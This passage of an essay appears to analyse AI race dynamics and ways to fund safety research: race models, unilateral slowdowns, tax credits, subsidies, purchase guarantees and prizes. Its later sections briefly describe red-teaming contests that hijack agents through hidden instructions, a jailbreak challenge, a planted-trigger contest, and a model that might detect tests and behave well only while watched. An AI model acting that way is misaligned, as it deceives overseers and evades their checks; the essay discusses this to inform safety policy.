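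People playing a simple race game behave somewhat as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and a higher immediate payoff, but they also increased the risk to the player who made them. That risk could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's choices and early momentum all contributed to unsafe development, so a taste for risk does not fully explain it. A company's board has more time to think than these players did, but the players were risking their own payoffs, whereas much of the risk from a frontier model falls on other people.

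### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. In their model, a state that leads by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)),

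where e is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the race's decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead matters. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and 88 per cent of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners increases the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut precautions to get ahead when they learn that they are close. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate, knowing each other's capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own if decisiveness (*m*) is above 6, and safer if it is below 6. States that don't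 even know their own capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 is one example of public information about a close rival. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority, but it launched its own satellite four months later. In the race to build long-range missiles, the Soviet Union kept its arsenal secret and exaggerated its size, hoping that the United States would give up. American officials instead believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it, since a few well-chosen episodes could fit many theories.

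Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which either the winner or the loser can cause a disaster. This is closer to AI, where every frontier developer trains and releases models. Each side can then free-ride on the other's precautions, which makes the race more dangerous whatever the two sides know about each other.

Frontier developers know a lot about one another, because customers and researchers compare their models as soon as they come out. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a small lead decides the race, public information is most dangerous under these conditions.

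It is not clear that a small lead decides the competition. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, when Mowshowitz says it was doing badly against its rivals, so a company can evidently lose ground for a few months and still grow quickly. But Anthropic doesn't seem to expect this to last. By Mowshowitz's account, its core business plan is to have AI improve the next generation of AI, and its prospectus warns that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A developer will treat even a short delay as damaging if it expects the first company that automates AI research to pull ahead permanently.

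Knowing how far ahead a rival is differs from having access to its discoveries. In Gan's model, if all developers immediately publish what they learn about making AI more capable, none can get ahead, so they slow to the pace they would choose together. In practice, developers keep much of this work secret. Outsiders could also change the incentives directly. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of related work with Trager and Emery-Xu, reports that subsidies or penalties tied to reaching a set level of safety can work much better than plain subsidies for safety research.

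### Can one developer slow down alone?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. They wrote that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own.

Amodei's first essay followed in September. He argued that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities because AI was speeding up AI research, and because a more capable group of agents that behaved like the ones that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as intended.

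His plan had three steps. First, Anthropic would admit the outside evaluators on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and he wanted the government to waive antitrust law so that they could. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Altman and Elon Musk also said that AI development needed to slow down. But Huamani and Chan list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump as obstacles to slowing down.

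Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

In Gan's model, restraint by one company also achieves much less than a rule for all of them. If one developer cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research to the level the industry would choose together, its rivals slow only part of the way. Because computing power keeps growing, even halving the share across the whole industry, from 50 to 25 per cent, lengthens the critical period of development only from 18 to 22.1 months.

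In this model, spending more on safety reduces the risk of catastrophe far less than choosing a pace together. If a rule made every developer put a quarter of its computing power into safety research, up from 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. If developers moved at the pace they would choose together, it would fall to 4.1 per cent. The initial 75 per cent is an assumption, but the comparison shows that a large increase in safety research could leave much of the risk in place.

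The clearest example so far of restraint by one company is Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, explained that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had forced the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" for companies competing so closely.

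The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who presents the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, notes that Anthropic continued its other research, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate does not include any improvement in alignment or security, which was the delay's stated purpose.

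If the six-week delay had so little effect on progress, it probably didn't hurt Anthropic's competitive position much, so it is a weak test of whether a company will sacrifice a lead for safety. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether it was a real pause, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and needed the computing power for later stages of training. Another pointed out that, according to the essay, Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That would directly increase safety research, and could matter more than the delay.

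Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. These delays can add up across models. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can continue working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

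Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the 14-day offer is so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. Amodei calls it a small first step and wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock estimate that even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, well short of the year or two Amodei hoped to gain.

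## Do grants and tax credits buy additional safety research?

Research subsidies have worked well for small companies that are short of money. Frontier developers have plenty of money but not enough computing power or staff, so a subsidy may change their research much less.

### The cost of the next dollar

A developer that plans to spend $100 million on safety research will add another project only if it expects the project to be worth more than it costs. A subsidy therefore adds research by making the next project cheaper.

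A fixed grant for safety research in general doesn't make additional research cheaper for the developer. If a developer already plans to spend $100 million on safety research and the government gives it $20 million, it can put the grant towards that $100 million, and another dollar of research still costs it a dollar. A grant that covers the full cost of a specific project makes that project free for the developer. This adds research if the developer wouldn't otherwise have done the project, so the funder has to know what the developer was planning.

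A 25 per cent tax credit on all safety research cuts the developer's cost for each dollar of research to 75 cents. The developer chooses the projects, but the government also pays a quarter of the cost of research that was already planned. A credit on increases covers only spending above a base, such as last year's total. At the same rate, each dollar above that base still costs the developer 75 cents.

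Suppose two developers each spent $100 million last year. The first would spend $100 million again without a credit and $120 million with either credit. The second would spend $140 million regardless. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars.

| Developer | Spending without a credit | Spending with a credit | Cost of a credit on all spending | Cost of a credit on increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
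| Persuaded by the credit | 100 | 120 | 30 | 5 |
| Growing anyway | 140 | 140 | 35 | 10 |
| Total | 240 | 260 | 65 | 15 |

Both credits produce $20 million of additional research. A credit on all spending costs the government $3.25 for each additional dollar of research, while a credit on increases costs 75 cents. Even under the cheaper credit, two-thirds of the money goes to the developer that did not change its plans in response. This is a serious problem in an industry growing so fast that safety spending can rise sharply without any incentive.

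A credit on increases has another weakness if the base is last year's spending. An extra dollar this year earns the developer 25 cents, but it also raises next year's base by a dollar, which reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, that loss is worth 23 cents today, so a developer that looks ahead gains only about 2 cents per extra dollar, which will change few decisions. It could earn more by moving spending between years. If it alternated between spending nothing and $200 million, instead of spending $100 million every year, it would collect $50 million every second year without doing any more research. A fixed base, such as spending in 2025, would avoid both problems but would soon be out of date.

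### Proposals for a safety credit

Americans for Responsible Innovation began lobbying for a 25 per cent tax credit in March 2025. The group wanted Republicans to include it in that year's budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, written for the group, Haykel explains that the credit would be open to companies that develop frontier models and have research programmes on security and responsible development. Qualifying research also includes data privacy, alignment, robustness, fairness and methods for explaining what models do.

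A developer would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before, publish its findings, and maintain a public plan for detecting and responding to dangerous capabilities. The Treasury and the tax authorities would run the scheme, and *AI Security Tax Incentive* recommends that it expire after ten years.

The value of the credit is unclear. Haykel imagines a developer with $1 billion of income that spends $40 million on qualifying research. An ordinary 25 per cent tax credit would cut the company's tax bill by $10 million. But Haykel treats the $10 million as untaxed income, which at the American corporate tax rate of 21 per cent saves the company only $2.1 million, or about 5 per cent of what it spent.

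Haykel also applies the rate to the whole $40 million instead of to the increase. If the developer had spent $39 million the year before, a credit on the increase alone would be worth $250,000. If any increase qualifies the developer for a credit on all its spending, it could collect $10 million for spending one dollar more than the year before.

Congress passed the budget package in July 2025 without the safety credit. The package restored companies' right to deduct domestic research costs immediately instead of over five years, according to Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*. Companies can also claim an existing federal credit, worth up to 20 per cent of research spending above a base, or 14 per cent under a simpler method. Both the deduction and the credit apply to capability research as well as safety research, so they do little to shift developers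 from one to the other.

The legal scholars Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel proposed a broader plan in a 2025 draft, summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025). It combines a credit for safety research, a credit for customers who buy safe AI products, and rising tax penalties for companies that fail to meet safety standards. The penalties would pay for public safety research. Narotzki, who reviewed the draft, adds that a developer could have to repay its earlier tax benefits if its systems later caused a serious safety failure. Narotzki also notes that tax officials may lack the expertise to tell real safety work from superficial work.

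The published version, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* (2026), puts more emphasis on rewards. Its abstract still includes the two credits and taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers, but no longer mentions escalating penalties. *Racing to Safety* argues that American policymakers see ordinary safety rules as a handicap in a race with China, but that a tax credit can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable.

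Arbel was still campaigning for tax credits in April 2026. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) suggests that a business using a certified AI service might get a tax credit of 10 per cent on its bill. The credit would affect foreign developers too, because they would need the certificate to compete for American customers. But it would reward safer products, and a developer might earn the certificate by using known precautions without doing any new research.

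The most recent request from a developer concerns the tax credit for research in general, not just safety research. In June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to change the credit's rule on rented computers, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026). Companies can claim the credit for renting a computer only if they are not its "primary user", which may exclude AI companies that reserve whole blocks of a data centre. The article supports the change because reserving capacity is different from owning it. But the change would also make capability research cheaper, which could increase the risk.

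### Subsidies in a race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model what happens when computing power gets cheaper for developers in a race. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety, *X*ₛ, and performance, *X*ₚ. These produce a level of performance *p* and a level of safety *s*:

*p* = *B* *X*ₚᵝ

*s* = *A* *X*ₛᵅ / *p*ᶿ

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power. If θ is above 0, more capable systems are harder to make safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and its chance of avoiding a disaster is *s*/(1 + *s*), so an *s* of 4 gives an 80 per cent chance. In the main version of the model, either developer can cause a disaster, and the winner collects the prize only if neither does.

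When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power for all of them reduces the risk only if θ is less than α/β. Otherwise, performance improves faster than safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a related result for a race to build artificial general intelligence. In their model, giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it can make disaster more or less likely depending on how many companies are competing.

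A government could instead subsidise only the computing power that developers use for safety. To see what this would do in Jensen and colleagues' model, take two identical developers whose safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing power. Each starts with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster, so the chance that at least one of them causes one is 36 per cent. A disaster costs them the prize and nothing else. If the government then pays half the price of computing power for safety, solving the model's equations gives these results:

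| Result | Performance does not affect safety (θ = 0) | Doubling performance halves *s* (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for safety | +76% | +82% |
| Developers' own spending on safety | −12% | −9% |
| Computing power used for performance | +11% | +19% |
| Chance of a disaster | 29% | 31% |
| Chance of a disaster if the subsidy also covers performance | 29% | 36% |

When a subsidy is restricted to safety, developers do much more safety work, but they spend less of their own money on it and more on performance. A disaster would destroy the winner's prize, so a lower risk of disaster makes the prize worth more, and each developer tries harder to win. The government can check that its own money goes to safety, but it can't stop developers from moving their other money to performance. The restriction is still useful if performance makes safety harder, because a subsidy for all computing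 power would then leave the risk of disaster at 36 per cent.

A follow-up to this model, summarised in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, considers a subsidy on all of a developer's spending. The developer receives it only if an auditor certifies that its plans will reach a set level of safety. The auditor judges the safety the developer will achieve after receiving the money. If the developer shifts so much spending to performance that it misses the target, it loses the whole subsidy. This can produce more safety for less public money than a subsidy restricted to safety research.

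The level of safety is difficult to certify. An auditor can test whether a model refuses to help with a known kind of attack, but nobody can reliably measure the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe. Arbel points out that many existing safety benchmarks largely track how capable a model is. A developer could therefore pass these benchmarks by building a more capable model.

Subsidising only the most careful developer doesn't reliably help either. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk, because rivals may cut corners to catch up. Even a subsidy to a developer that is somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals often makes the race more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues checked these results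 by computer for many combinations of assumptions but did not prove that they always hold.

### What research subsidies did elsewhere

The best evidence on tax credits comes from Britain. In 2008 the government raised the asset limit for companies claiming its more generous research tax relief from €43 million to €86 million. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) compared companies just below the new limit with companies just above it. The two groups were otherwise similar, so a difference that appeared after the change was probably due to the tax relief.

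Companies that qualified for the tax relief did more research and obtained more patents, and the effect lasted up to seven years. In an earlier version of the study (2016), Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimated that each 1 per cent fall in the after-tax cost of research raised research spending by about 2.6 per cent. They calculated that British business research would have been about 10 per cent lower between 2006 and 2011 without the relief.

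Companies also produced more innovations when a tax change affected other companies working on similar technology, in a comparison designed to isolate the effect of that change. A credit can therefore add to shared knowledge without requiring anyone to publish, at least in industries where companies patent what they find. A patent discloses an invention to competitors, but an AI developer may keep an internal safety method secret.

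The strongest evidence on grants comes from the US Department of Energy, which ranks small companies that apply for research money. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) compared companies ranked just high enough to win with those that just missed, using applications from 1995 to 2013 (Howell 2019). An early grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent in Howell's 2014 draft, and also increased its patents and revenue. The department's grants can also encourage related innovation by other companies (Cohen et al. 2026).

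Larger grants did much less. Companies that won the first grant could apply for a second of about $1 million, which had no measurable effect except for a small increase in patents, weighted by citations from later patents. Howell writes in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that almost 40 per cent of the first winners did not apply for the second grant, and finds signs that those that did were the weaker companies. Offering more money may therefore attract worse applicants.

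The grants seem to have worked because companies needed the money. Howell finds it unlikely that the awards helped by showing investors that a company was good. A European study by Santoleri et al. tested this explanation directly and found that companies that received an official mark of quality but no grant did not perform any better afterward.

When a tax break appears to increase research spending, part of the increase can be other expenses relabelled as research. In China, companies that spent more than a set share of their sales on research could pay corporate tax at 15 per cent instead of 25 per cent. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021) used tax records and found that many companies reported research spending just above the threshold. Some of the increase was real, but relabelled expenses made up about a quarter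 of the research spending they reported.

Other work would probably be easier to relabel as AI safety research, since counting routine model training as safety work can raise a developer's reported safety share several times over. Arbel thinks developers are unlikely to game a credit, because they already have ample reason to invest in capabilities. A modest subsidy would not justify an elaborate scheme to divert money, especially if exposure would damage the company's reputation. This is a fair answer to the fear that safety credits would finance more capable models, but a developer could still claim the credit by relabeling work it already does, without diverting any money.

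### Rich companies short of chips and people

The British and American effects were largest among companies that had trouble raising money. Frontier developers are in a very different position. Anthropic has $131 billion in hand, which could pay for many years of safety research. If its safety computing cost about $440 million in the third quarter of 2026, as the rough estimate above suggests, a 25 per cent credit on all of it would have been worth about $110 million, less than 1 per cent of the quarter's revenue.

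Arbel replies that the credit would be meant to change how a rich company spends its money. His model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for developing treatments for rare diseases. The companies had never lacked money, but regulators approved hundreds of such drugs over the following decades. Arbel thinks a safety credit could similarly influence a research director's decision about who gets the next team of engineers or batch of chips.

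Tax credits could in principle buy additional safety research, but the US Orphan Drug Act is limited evidence that they would. The Act gave companies seven years of exclusive sales as well as a tax credit, so the number of drugs approved doesn't show what the credit achieved alone. Drug companies also had to satisfy a regulator that each drug worked, and safety research has no comparable test.

Whether a credit changes a developer's decision also depends on the gap between the returns on its alternatives. Suppose a developer expects to earn $1.50 from each dollar of computing power it uses for capability research and 90 cents from each dollar it uses for safety research. A 25 per cent credit raises the return on safety research to $1.15, but capability research still earns more. The same credit would change the decision if capability research returned only $1.10.

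The effect of additional safety research also depends on where the computing power for it comes from. In Gan's model, a developer has a fixed supply of computing power, so it can do more safety research only by serving customers less or by doing less capability research. Only cutting capability research delays the developer's capability advances, which gives safety researchers more time. An ordinary tax credit rewards both choices equally. IFP, an American think tank, proposes a more specific incentive in its 2026 plan for pacing AI, under which companies would be rewarded for moving resources from automated AI research into safety research or into spreading the use of existing AI if the automated research passed a danger threshold.

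When qualified researchers are scarce, a subsidy can raise their pay without adding any research. Suppose only 1,000 people can do a certain kind of safety research, each earns $1 million, and all of them already do it. A 25 per cent credit lets developers offer each of them $1.33 million at the same net cost. If developers bid against one another, salaries rise by a third and the amount of research stays the same. Over time the higher pay might attract more people to the field, but it would add little research in the first year.

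The evidence better supports grants to researchers outside the frontier companies. A university group or small nonprofit may have a good idea and no money to test it, much like the energy companies Howell studied. A funder can therefore be more confident that the project would not have gone ahead without the grant. The UK-led Alignment Project funds such researchers. These grants can't replace all research inside the companies, since some of it needs access to unreleased models. Outside researchers also compete for the same scarce chips and people.

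A large enough subsidy could still lead a frontier developer to do more safety research. Tsoy finds that subsidies raise both safety investment and profits but, unlike fines, require public money. Changing Anthropic's choices through the tax system might cost a government billions of dollars a year, much of it spent on research the company would have done anyway.

### Paying only for published research

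Haykel argues that a requirement to publish would help the whole field and let outsiders judge whether the credit was producing useful research. It could also keep the government from paying for research that developers would do anyway. In the earlier example, a $12 million project saved the developer $2 million in losses and brought in $11 million of extra sales as long as the results stayed secret. A 25 per cent credit would pay the developer only $3 million to publish, so the developer would turn it down and keep the results secret. The government would then save its money for findings with less commercial value, which developers are most likely to neglect.

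The condition would not stop a developer from claiming the credit for papers it had always intended to publish. The benefit to others also depends on what the developer releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let companies withhold details for security reasons, which makes sense when a finding shows how to defeat a model's safeguards. But the developer knows best which details are dangerous to release, and it has a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger.

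Arbel suggests another way to reward developers for sharing, in which they patent a safety method and license it to everyone at a modest royalty. They would recover part of their costs from rivals, but rivals that face little liability for harm may not want the method even at a low price.

Publishing can also speed up a race. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a developer that can publicly warn of a danger. The warning leads to defensive action, which makes an accident less likely, but it can also prompt a rival to speed up its own research, which makes an accident more likely. The developer's reward for issuing warnings is the fall in its own expected accident losses plus any subsidy. A larger reward leads to more warnings, which reduces the risk at first, but beyond a certain point the rival's acceleration outweighs the extra protection. If the risk is lowest at a reward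 of $10 million, then above $20 million public warnings do more harm than good.

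## Can prizes and purchase guarantees pay for safety results?

Grants and tax credits pay for research whether or not it finds anything, and a funder usually can't tell how hard the researchers tried. A funder that pays only for results doesn't need to know, because researchers who fail get nothing, and it doesn't have to pick the right team in advance. *AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026) suggests that paying only for results works best when nobody can predict who will succeed but success is easy to recognise.

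The payment has to make up for the risk of failure. Suppose the $12 million project from the earlier example has only a 40 per cent chance of working. If the developer gets nothing else out of it, it will need a prize of at least $30 million, since 40 per cent of $30 million is $12 million. The prize is still worth offering, because success would prevent $40 million of harm. But a prize above $37.5 million would be too big, because it would attract a second team, assuming that the two succeed or fail independently and split the prize if both succeed. The second attempt would cost $12 million, but raising the chance of success from 40 to 64 per cent is worth only $9.6 million to society.

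A small research group may not be able to wait until it has results to be paid, so it may need a grant as well. A developer can also collect a prize for a project it would have done anyway, so paying for results doesn't guarantee additional research.

A prize rewards a defined achievement. A bounty pays people for each flaw they find in a product. In an advance market commitment, funders promise to subsidise purchases of a product if a company supplies one that meets their specification.

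### A guaranteed market for vaccines

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the scheme, review its results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

A vaccine maker has to pay for research and a factory before it negotiates a price. Once it has spent the money, buyers can press for a price that barely covers the cost of making each dose. A company that expects this will build too small a factory, or none, unless it is protected by a purchase guarantee made before it invests.

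Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, ran the scheme. Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose. The countries needed an estimated 200 million doses a year, and a company's share of the fund matched the share of those doses it promised to supply. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 per cent, which entitled each to $225 million. According to *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), a briefing by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, the fund paid an extra $3.50 a dose on the first 21 per cent of doses. At the maximum price, a company would therefore receive an average of about $4.25 a dose over the whole contract.

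Linking the money to capacity was important because a plain subsidy per dose would have let a single manufacturer collect the whole fund with a small factory. A bigger factory would only have brought the money sooner.

By 2018 the pneumococcal vaccine reached nearly half the young children in the eligible countries. Kremer and colleagues report that it had saved an estimated 700,000 lives, but they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. Their best comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. In Gavi's countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine did. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. *Unjournal Evals*, an outside review of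 the paper, calls for further checks on its estimates.

The two vaccines also differed in other ways. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* notes that several other programmes and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization helped the pneumococcal vaccine. Gavi's final evaluation concludes that the commitment sped up supply and uptake, but that demand might have been high even without it.

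The commitment did little for research. One vaccine had been on the market since 2000, and two that met the specification were already in advanced development when the donors chose the disease. The final evaluation found no evidence that the commitment had accelerated new vaccines, although the commitment did lead manufacturers to develop multi-dose vials, which cut costs.

Critics also think the donors paid too much. MSF points out that 82 per cent of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK. Kremer and colleagues reply that a lower offer might have driven the companies away. In one of their calculations, offering $3.50 is better than offering $2 if there is even a 4 per cent chance that the companies would refuse the lower price. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90.

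The vaccine scheme is better evidence that purchase guarantees can spread AI safety tools that nearly exist than that they can lead to new inventions. In the earlier example, a developer without liability would be deterred from using even a free safety finding because it would lose $1 million by doing so. A purchase subsidy could cover that loss. OscarD suggests a commitment to buy devices that would let data centres run AI models but not train them. Kremer and colleagues think products further from completion might bring larger benefits, but they expect politics to favour nearly finished ones, because the companies making them have more reason to lobby.

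### Faster review as a reward

The United States also rewards drug developers with faster reviews. A company that wins approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease receives a voucher, which gives another drug a target review time of 6 months instead of 10. The company can use the voucher or sell it. GAO's *FDA's Priority Review Voucher Programs* (2020), a study by Congress's audit office, found sale prices from about $67 million to $350 million.

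Many of the vouchers rewarded old drugs. *Priority without progress* (Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim, 2026) examines all 14 tropical-disease vouchers awarded from 2007 to 2024. American approval typically came about nine years after a country with the disease had first approved or used the drug. India approved miltefosine, a treatment for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis, in 2002. A company bought the drug for $8.5 million in 2008, and a later owner gathered existing studies, won American approval in 2014 and sold the voucher for $125 million. The law required neither a new drug nor a reliable supply for patients, and the paper describes frequent shortages of miltefosine since then.

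Some vouchers did better. Patients in more than 150 countries have received bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug that earned its developer a voucher, though public and charitable funding also supported its development. The chief executive of the organisation that developed moxidectin, a drug for river blindness, told Duke University that the voucher's value had attracted the money to finish developing it.

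Congress extended vouchers to drugs for rare childhood diseases in 2012. The patient group NORD counts 43 such diseases that had no treatment before a drug earned a voucher, though this doesn't show that the vouchers led to the drugs. *Impact Of The Priority Review Voucher Program On Drug Development* (2019) compared these drugs with ineligible drugs for rare adult diseases. It found no change in the rate at which new drugs started or completed trials, only faster progress from the first phase of trials to the second. All seven companies that GAO interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, and one called them pivotal. Rethink Priorities' *Priority review vouchers for tropical diseases* concludes from four studies that a large, consistent effect on research is unlikely but a small one is possible. Congress nonetheless renewed the childhood programme in February 2026 and ordered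 another study of its effectiveness, according to Akin's *Congress rallies to extend rare pediatric disease priority review voucher program*.

### Prizes and bounties for AI safety

Prizes for AI safety have been small. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano announced in *AI alignment prize winners and next round* that six winners shared $15,000 in an early contest for alignment research, which drew more than 40 entrants. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, later offered $250,000 for new tests of AI safety, including three first prizes of $50,000.

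Most of the recent money has gone to people who find flaws. In October 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched a contest with $300,000 in prizes. Contestants try to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in places the agents read, such as web pages. According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes, so rivals can at least share the cost of testing. Gray Swan's chief executive says that skilled contestants in its first contest, in 2024, could usually get past even the best models' safeguards within about a day, and that models have since become much more robust. The contests may have helped, but developers also had other reasons to improve their safeguards.

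In February 2025, Anthropic ran its own challenge to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer questions it should refuse. It offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass all eight levels, or $20,000 if they used a universal jailbreak, a single technique that worked on every level. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, and four teams earned a total of $55,000. Anthropic paid about $160 in prizes per participant, which is very cheap for so much testing.

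Rewards have since risen. OpenAI (2026) doubled its top payment for a universal jailbreak on dangerous biology to $50,000 in July. Its broader safety bounty seems to have paid out little. When *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* appeared, OpenAI had rewarded only six reports, and the recent average was $250, the minimum. Perhaps the products had few serious flaws, few people were looking, or OpenAI judged reports strictly. OpenAI (2026) accepts a report of a hidden instruction only if the instruction hijacks an agent at least half the time, although an attacker may need it to work only once.

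OpenAI pays more for ordinary security flaws, such as software bugs that let intruders in. In November 2026 it raised the top reward to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Even that is less than 2 per cent of the $12 million project's cost. Bounties of this size can pay for testing particular products, but they can't finance a large research programme.

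### Results that a funder can check

Some safety results are easy to check. Suppose a funder wants a program that never reads memory outside its own area, since this kind of error can expose secrets. The funder can write the requirement mathematically and pay for a proof that the program meets it. Proof-checking software then tests every step, so the funder doesn't have to trust the developer or understand how it found the proof. But the requirement may leave something out. For example, a program with no memory errors could still send a password to the wrong person.

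Nobody knows how to write a comparable specification for an honest model. A funder could test a model in 1,000 conversations, but a model that lies in one conversation out of 10,000 would have about a 90 per cent chance of passing. That figure assumes that the test resembles ordinary use. The model might detect the test and behave well only while it lasts, or the developer might train it to pass in order to win the prize.

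Organisers can avoid part of this problem by planting the fault themselves. OscarD describes a $50,000 contest run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which entrants had to find a hidden trigger the organisers had built into a model. The judges knew the answer, so they could check entries easily. But a method that finds a planted trigger may miss deception that arises on its own during training.

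OscarD doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment precisely enough for a technical prize. One alternative is a prize of perhaps billions of dollars that pays only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees, with high certainty, that someone has solved the problem. A panel can reject an entry that meets the rules as written but misses their purpose. But a panel also makes the prize less predictable, and entrants may try to please the judges instead of solving the problem.

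A purchase commitment can include a market test. Kremer and colleagues recommend that countries pay part of the price of a vaccine whose features are hard to predict, so that donors don't waste money on one that meets the specification but nobody wants. AI developers who paid a fifth of the price of a monitoring tool would likewise have a reason to reject a useless one. But they may also reject a useful one, because a developer bears only part of the harm the tool would prevent, unlike a country buying vaccines for its own children.

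Researchers also have to believe that the funder will pay, perhaps ten years after they start. A promise as loosely worded as OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge would not reassure them. A funder can make a prize more credible by putting the money in a separate, financially secure fund and letting independent judges award it. These safeguards matter most when an AI company offers the prize, because it may not want to reward a finding that would delay its own products.

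### Must the winner share the method?

A prize can make researchers more secretive, because anyone who shares a partial result may help a rival win. Teams then repeat one another's work, including the failures. OscarD suggests smaller prizes along the way for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the winners share their findings.

The funder can also make publication a condition of the main prize. The developer that turned down the $3 million tax credit would publish its finding for a prize of more than $11 million. This could be a good use of public money, since the finding would prevent another $30 million of harm if all three rivals used it. A funder can base a prize on what the result is worth to everyone, whereas a tax credit depends on what the research cost.

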